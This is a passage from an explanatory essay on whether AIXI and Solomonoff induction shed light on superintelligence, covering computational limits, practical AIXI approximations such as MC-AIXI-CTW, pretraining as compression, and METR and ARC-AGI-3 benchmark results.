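Physicists use approximations instead. titotal compares a fast one, whose running time grows as $N^3$, with a more accurate one that grows as $N^4$. Starting from one minute for the fast method with 100 electrons on a 128-core machine, he gets roughly these times:

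| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods count as fast in complexity theory, because their running times grow as a fixed power of $N$. This is the opposite of the travelling salesman problem, which is hard in theory but often manageable in practice. The faster method often gives less than half the true band gap. The more accurate one comes much closer, but in results published in 2006 it was still wrong by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

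These figures describe existing methods, and titotal says that quantum computers might do much better. Some people expect a superintelligence to find a good enough approximation, and he asks how they could be sure that one exists. That is a fair question, but anyone who is sure that none exists must also explain how they know. The machine could also make the crystal and measure its band gap instead of calculating it.

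### Limits that remain

Some limits don't depend on the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list several from physics, including Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. Erasing $10^{30}$ bits would take at least 800 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as a European household uses in three months. Real computers use far more energy than the minimum, so the principle leaves room for them to become much more efficient.

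It can still rule out particular methods. A machine that tries every possible 256-bit encryption key and erases one bit per attempt needs at least $3\times10^{56}$ joules, roughly what three trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. But this limit applies only to trying every key, and there are other ways to read the message. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency has got round strong encryption by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys.

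Time constrains experiments as well as calculations. A trial to test whether a drug helps patients live five years longer takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the result. A faster thinker could design better trials and run more of them at once. Genewein and colleagues also include the difficulty of manipulating matter among the limits. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't exist in a finite space or with finite energy.

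More computing power can't replace missing observations either. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is useless. In other cases the necessary information was never in the data. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with someone for a week and then learns that their password is the name of their first cat. Unless the cat came up in conversation, the AI can do little better than try common names.

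Genewein and colleagues include complexity theory in their list too, but add that its limits are often worst-case bounds and that approximate solutions often work well in practice. In the encryption key example, the task and method are specified exactly enough to calculate the minimum resources required. Nobody yet knows which calculations, measurements and experiments a cure for ageing would need, so we can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could find one.

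## What have attempts to approximate the ideal shown?

Nobody can run AIXI, but several people have built or designed approximations of it. Their results are evidence about the closeness premise, the claim that a real machine could approximate the ideal closely enough to share its abilities. An approximation that ran on ordinary computers and kept the ideal's strengths would support the premise better than any intuition could.

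### AIXI with limits on time and length

Hutter's AIXItl, which he described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and allows each one $t$ steps per action. Every program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Because a bad program might output an inflated estimate, AIXItl uses only programs whose estimates are provably never too high. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter claims it is superior to any other agent with the same two limits.

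The comparison favors AIXItl, because the programs it is compared with get $t$ steps per action, while AIXItl has to run all the programs, which takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If $t$ is 1,000 and a computer performs a billion steps per second, AIXItl needs about one second per action for programs of up to 20 bits and 13 days for programs of up to 40 bits. For programs of up to 60 bits, which is less than eight letters of plain text, it needs about 37,000 years. AIXItl proves that a computable version of the ideal exists, but hardly any interesting program is short enough for it to run in practice.

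### Eight small games and Pacman

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) kept the structure of AIXI's formula and replaced the two parts that required the most computation. The resulting agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, ran on an ordinary workstation.

The agent considers only prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. Each tree gives a probability for the next bit based on the most recent bits of the agent's history, up to a fixed maximum. Simpler trees get more weight, as in the universal prior. There are 26 possible trees if the maximum is three bits and about 210 billion if it is six. A method called context tree weighting computes the exact weighted average over all of them without handling each one separately, because the trees share most of their branches. With a maximum of six bits, it needs only about six updates for each new bit.

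For most tasks the maximum was 96 bits, which makes the number of trees more than $10^{28}$ digits long. That is far more than the $2^{400}$ programs that make exhaustive search impossible, so a huge number of hypotheses is not an obstacle in itself. Adding up the weights of programs is hard because programs in general have no shared structure that would make the sum as quick to compute.

The second change is that the agent plans by simulating a limited number of futures, concentrating on the actions that have done best so far, whereas AIXI averages over every possible future. The agent had to learn each task by acting and observing the results, without being told the rules. The table shows how much experience and search it needed to play nearly perfectly.

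| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rewarded cell in a row of four, with no useful observations | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Find cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Listen for a tiger, then choose one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| The same, but stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| Find one corner of a 4 × 4 grid, with no useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
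| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent usually chose at random, but after winning with rock it always played rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This produces one certain win every four rounds on average, while the other rounds cancel out, so it averages 0.25 points per round, as the agent did.

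The hardest task was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever lay in a straight line from it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Each move added 26 bits to the agent's history, so it could consider only hypotheses in which the next event depended on fewer than four previous moves.

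The agent did at least as well as two rival learning programs on the tasks where Veness and colleagues compared them, and its performance on Pacman improved with more experience and more search. These results showed that AIXI's formula can lead to a working program. They are weaker evidence for the ideal's most remarkable property, its need for very little data, because the approximation took five million cycles to master a game with three cards. Its guarantees also apply only to environments with fixed rules and a limited memory, in which the agent can always recover from a mistake. Genewein and colleagues still describe practical algorithms that scale up from AIXI as elusive.

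### Training a network on random programs

A machine could learn beforehand what running programs would predict, instead of running them whenever it needs a prediction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs, ran them, and trained neural networks to predict each symbol of their output from the symbols before it.

Suppose again that only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits, and that the two shorter ones print 1 next. If someone writes 32,768 programs by tossing coins, the 10-bit program should turn up about 32 times, the 12-bit program 8 times and the 15-bit program once. So out of 41 training sequences that begin with these data, 40 continue with a 1. At each step the training procedure gives the network a penalty of

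$$-\log_2 a$$

where $a$ is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came. The average penalty is lowest if the network predicts a 1 with probability 40/41, which is exactly what Solomonoff induction predicts. The network needs no list of programs to do this, because the training data already contain the right frequencies.

Since some programs never stop, the procedure has to cut them off. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies approach Solomonoff's probabilities as the number of samples and the limits on program length, running time and output increase. A network's predictions would approach them too, if the network is large enough to represent the probabilities and training finds the right settings. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and say that, given them, the conclusion follows "tautologically".

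The experiments tested how closely ordinary networks can approximate the ideal. The two largest networks were a Transformer, the type behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older type that reads symbols one at a time and keeps a running memory. Each network trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

One set of sequences came from randomly chosen suffix trees like those in MC-AIXI-CTW. Context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions for such sequences, so the researchers could measure how far the networks' predictions were from ideal. The large Transformer and LSTM matched context tree weighting almost exactly. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, at least for a class of sources far simpler than the class of all programs.

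A second set contained 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the large Transformer did best. The third used the output of random programs in a language with seven instructions. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for these, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a bound based on the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks beat the bound. But Solomonoff induction would beat it too, because it adds the weights of every other program that fits, so we can't tell from this result how close the networks came to the ideal. The networks also predicted worse when the underlying program was longer.

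Networks trained on random programs did somewhat better than guessing on the other two kinds of sequence, so they had learned patterns of some general use. However, the Transformers predicted poorly when the sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols. Solomonoff induction's total error is finite however long the sequence is, and a network that had fully learned its method would not fail just because the sequence was longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that their networks share Solomonoff induction's universality.

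Random programs also rarely produce material that people care about. One could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but no training run would include it. Human writing avoids this problem because it is already about things people want to predict.

### Pretraining as compression

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as learning to compress data by approximating Solomonoff induction.

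The same probabilities can be used to predict text and to compress it. If a model gives the next word a probability of one quarter, a suitable code can store that word in about 2 bits, while a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10. A lower training loss therefore means a shorter file. To shorten the file further, the network has to use more of the regularities behind the text, such as grammar, arithmetic or the plot of a novel. In this view, pretraining is universal compression with limited resources, and it improves as the network and the data grow.

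A predictor alone does not act, but it could in principle do most of AIXI's planning. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an agent, AIQI, that never simulates its surroundings. For each available action, it predicts how much reward it will collect over a set number of steps, using a weighted average of many possible predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally picks one at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible from its current situation. AIXI has no such guarantee because it never explores at random.

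This brings the theory closer to practice, since most practical systems that learn from rewards also lack an explicit model of the world. But the proof requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true consequences of its own behaviour, and Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, which no ordinary computer can replace. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to do well, and AIQI, like BayesExp, can satisfy it while stuck in a trap.

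*From AGI to ASI* gives these two ideas as theoretical reasons why present training methods might achieve a great deal. A sufficiently good predictor with some planning added might be a general agent, though Genewein and colleagues leave open how far current AI agents fit this description.

### More than a new description?

One can describe any improving predictor as approaching the ideal predictor. If that description would have fitted equally well whatever language models had done, it gives no reason to expect anything of the next model. It is useful as evidence only if it leads to a prediction that could fail, or to a guarantee that still holds when the predictor is only approximately right.

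Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a preprint from October, work out what happens to the guarantee. Let $\eta$ be the total number of bits by which a predictor's expected penalty exceeds that of the ideal. If one averages over all sources with the ideal's own weights, the predictor's total squared error exceeds the ideal's by at most

$$\eta \ln 2$$

So a predictor that is nearly ideal in training is nearly ideal on average. For a particular source $\mu$, however, the total error can be of the order of

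$$K(\mu) + \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$$

and Li and Teng prove that this bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. With $\eta$ at a thousandth of a bit, the second term is about 1 for a source of 10 bits, about 1,000 for a source of 20 bits, and about a billion for a source of 40 bits. The ideal's own error grows only in proportion to $K(\mu)$.

A predictor can score almost as well as the ideal in training and still fail after a rare opening. Suppose the ideal gives some opening sequence a chance of one in a million. A second predictor copies the ideal everywhere else, but after this opening it gives 0 and 1 equal odds for each of the next 1,000 symbols. This adds at most one bit to the penalty per symbol, and only one time in a million, so the expected penalty rises by no more than a thousandth of a bit, which would barely change the training score. Yet in a world that starts with this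 opening, the second predictor is useless for 1,000 symbols.

This is a serious problem for the closeness premise because claims about superintelligence often concern situations that are rare in any training data, such as inferring a new law of physics. A tiny average shortfall does not rule out large errors in those situations. Li and Teng's result is about the worst case, though, and a real network's mistakes may be spread more evenly.

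The theory also suggests that developers can reduce errors on an important but rare kind of task by giving it a larger share $\lambda$ of the training data. The part of the error bound that comes from imperfect training is proportional to $\eta/\lambda$, so for the same $\eta$, raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred makes that part 10,000 times smaller. Developers already train models on extra material for tasks they care about, so the theory mainly explains an existing practice.

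Nobody can measure $\eta$ for a large language model, because that would require knowing the ideal's penalty on the same data. The term containing $\eta$ also depends on the choice of universal machine, and if switching machines changes programs' lengths by up to 10 bits, the term can grow by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million.

Critics also dispute that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, as the title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows. The digits of π illustrate the difference. They look statistically random, so a compressor that relies on frequencies needs about 3.3 bits for every digit, however many it has seen. Solomonoff induction would soon predict them all, because a short program prints them. One could test language models on sequences from short programs that appear nowhere in their training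 data. If models got steadily better at this as they grew, without special training, that would favor the comparison with Solomonoff induction over the comparison with a statistical compressor.

Another possible test is how well compression carries over to new kinds of data. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small Transformers can learn to compress several kinds of data well, but generally do poorly on kinds they have not seen. They contrast this with large foundation models, which do transfer. Both results are consistent with the theory, which does not specify how large a network must be to generalise.

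### What brute force would have gained

Genewein and colleagues concede that modern AI was arguably not driven mainly by the theory of AIXI. Hutter and Legg are among them, so they had little reason to understate the theory's influence. They also think practical superintelligence may arrive before anyone unifies the theory with practice.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is a common argument for the importance of scale. He argued that, over the long run, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. If learning is a search through possible models and planning is a search through possible futures, then more computing power allows more search, and perhaps more intelligence.

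The failure of brute-force search beyond toy problems counts against this, and figures from Genewein and colleagues show that growth in computing power would have helped it little. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, or about a millionfold in total. If that increase had been spent on testing every program, the search could have covered programs 20 bits longer, which is the length of two or three letters. Over the same decade, neural networks went from recognising photographs to producing mathematical proofs.

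Genewein and colleagues attribute such progress to built-in assumptions that favour likely solutions, simplified models that shrink the space of possibilities, and learned estimates of a position's value that let a program judge it without playing the game to the end. They also estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen at least threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements. None of these improvements follows from AIXI's definition, which ignores how much computation a search requires.

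So the success of large models supports Sutton's emphasis on scale, but not exhaustive search. It also only weakly supports the closeness premise, because a system can become very capable without coming close to the ideal, as Deep Blue did at chess.

### Measuring the machines themselves

In 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote about the falling apple, no machine came near human ability across a wide range of tasks. People arguing that one could exist had to rely on the example of brains, theory and imagination, but today they can also test existing systems.

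METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond that length.

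ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer in spirit to AIXI because the player has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting, much as MC-AIXI-CTW did. People can solve all of the environments. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

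These results are much better evidence about existing machines than any theorem about AIXI. Real systems can complete many tasks that take a skilled person a working day, and can work out the rules of small unfamiliar worlds. The two September scores also show that the software around a model can matter as much as a new generation of models, which we would not have learned from any theory of ideal prediction.

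Measurement is less informative about machines that nobody has built, because both tests have a ceiling. A model that solves every environment that people can solve has matched people on that test, but its score can't show how much better than people it is. METR's longest tasks take about two working days. Harder tests will raise these ceilings, but writing the tasks and checking the answers becomes difficult when they are beyond human experts.

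One can also extrapolate the trend. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019, so the increase would take about ten months at the recent rate or two years at the longer-term rate. Even this short extrapolation depends heavily on which years one uses. A longer one must also assume that progress will not level off, and Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws have sometimes failed outside the measured range. An upper limit such as AIXI can't make up for the missing measurements.

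A language model's penalty on new text, which is also the quantity that Solomonoff induction keeps low, could continue to fall long after models predict text better than any person. But nobody knows how low it can go, so a drop from, say, 0.70 to 0.69 bits per character might be most of the remaining improvement or a tiny part of it. It is also not known in advance which abilities a given drop will bring.
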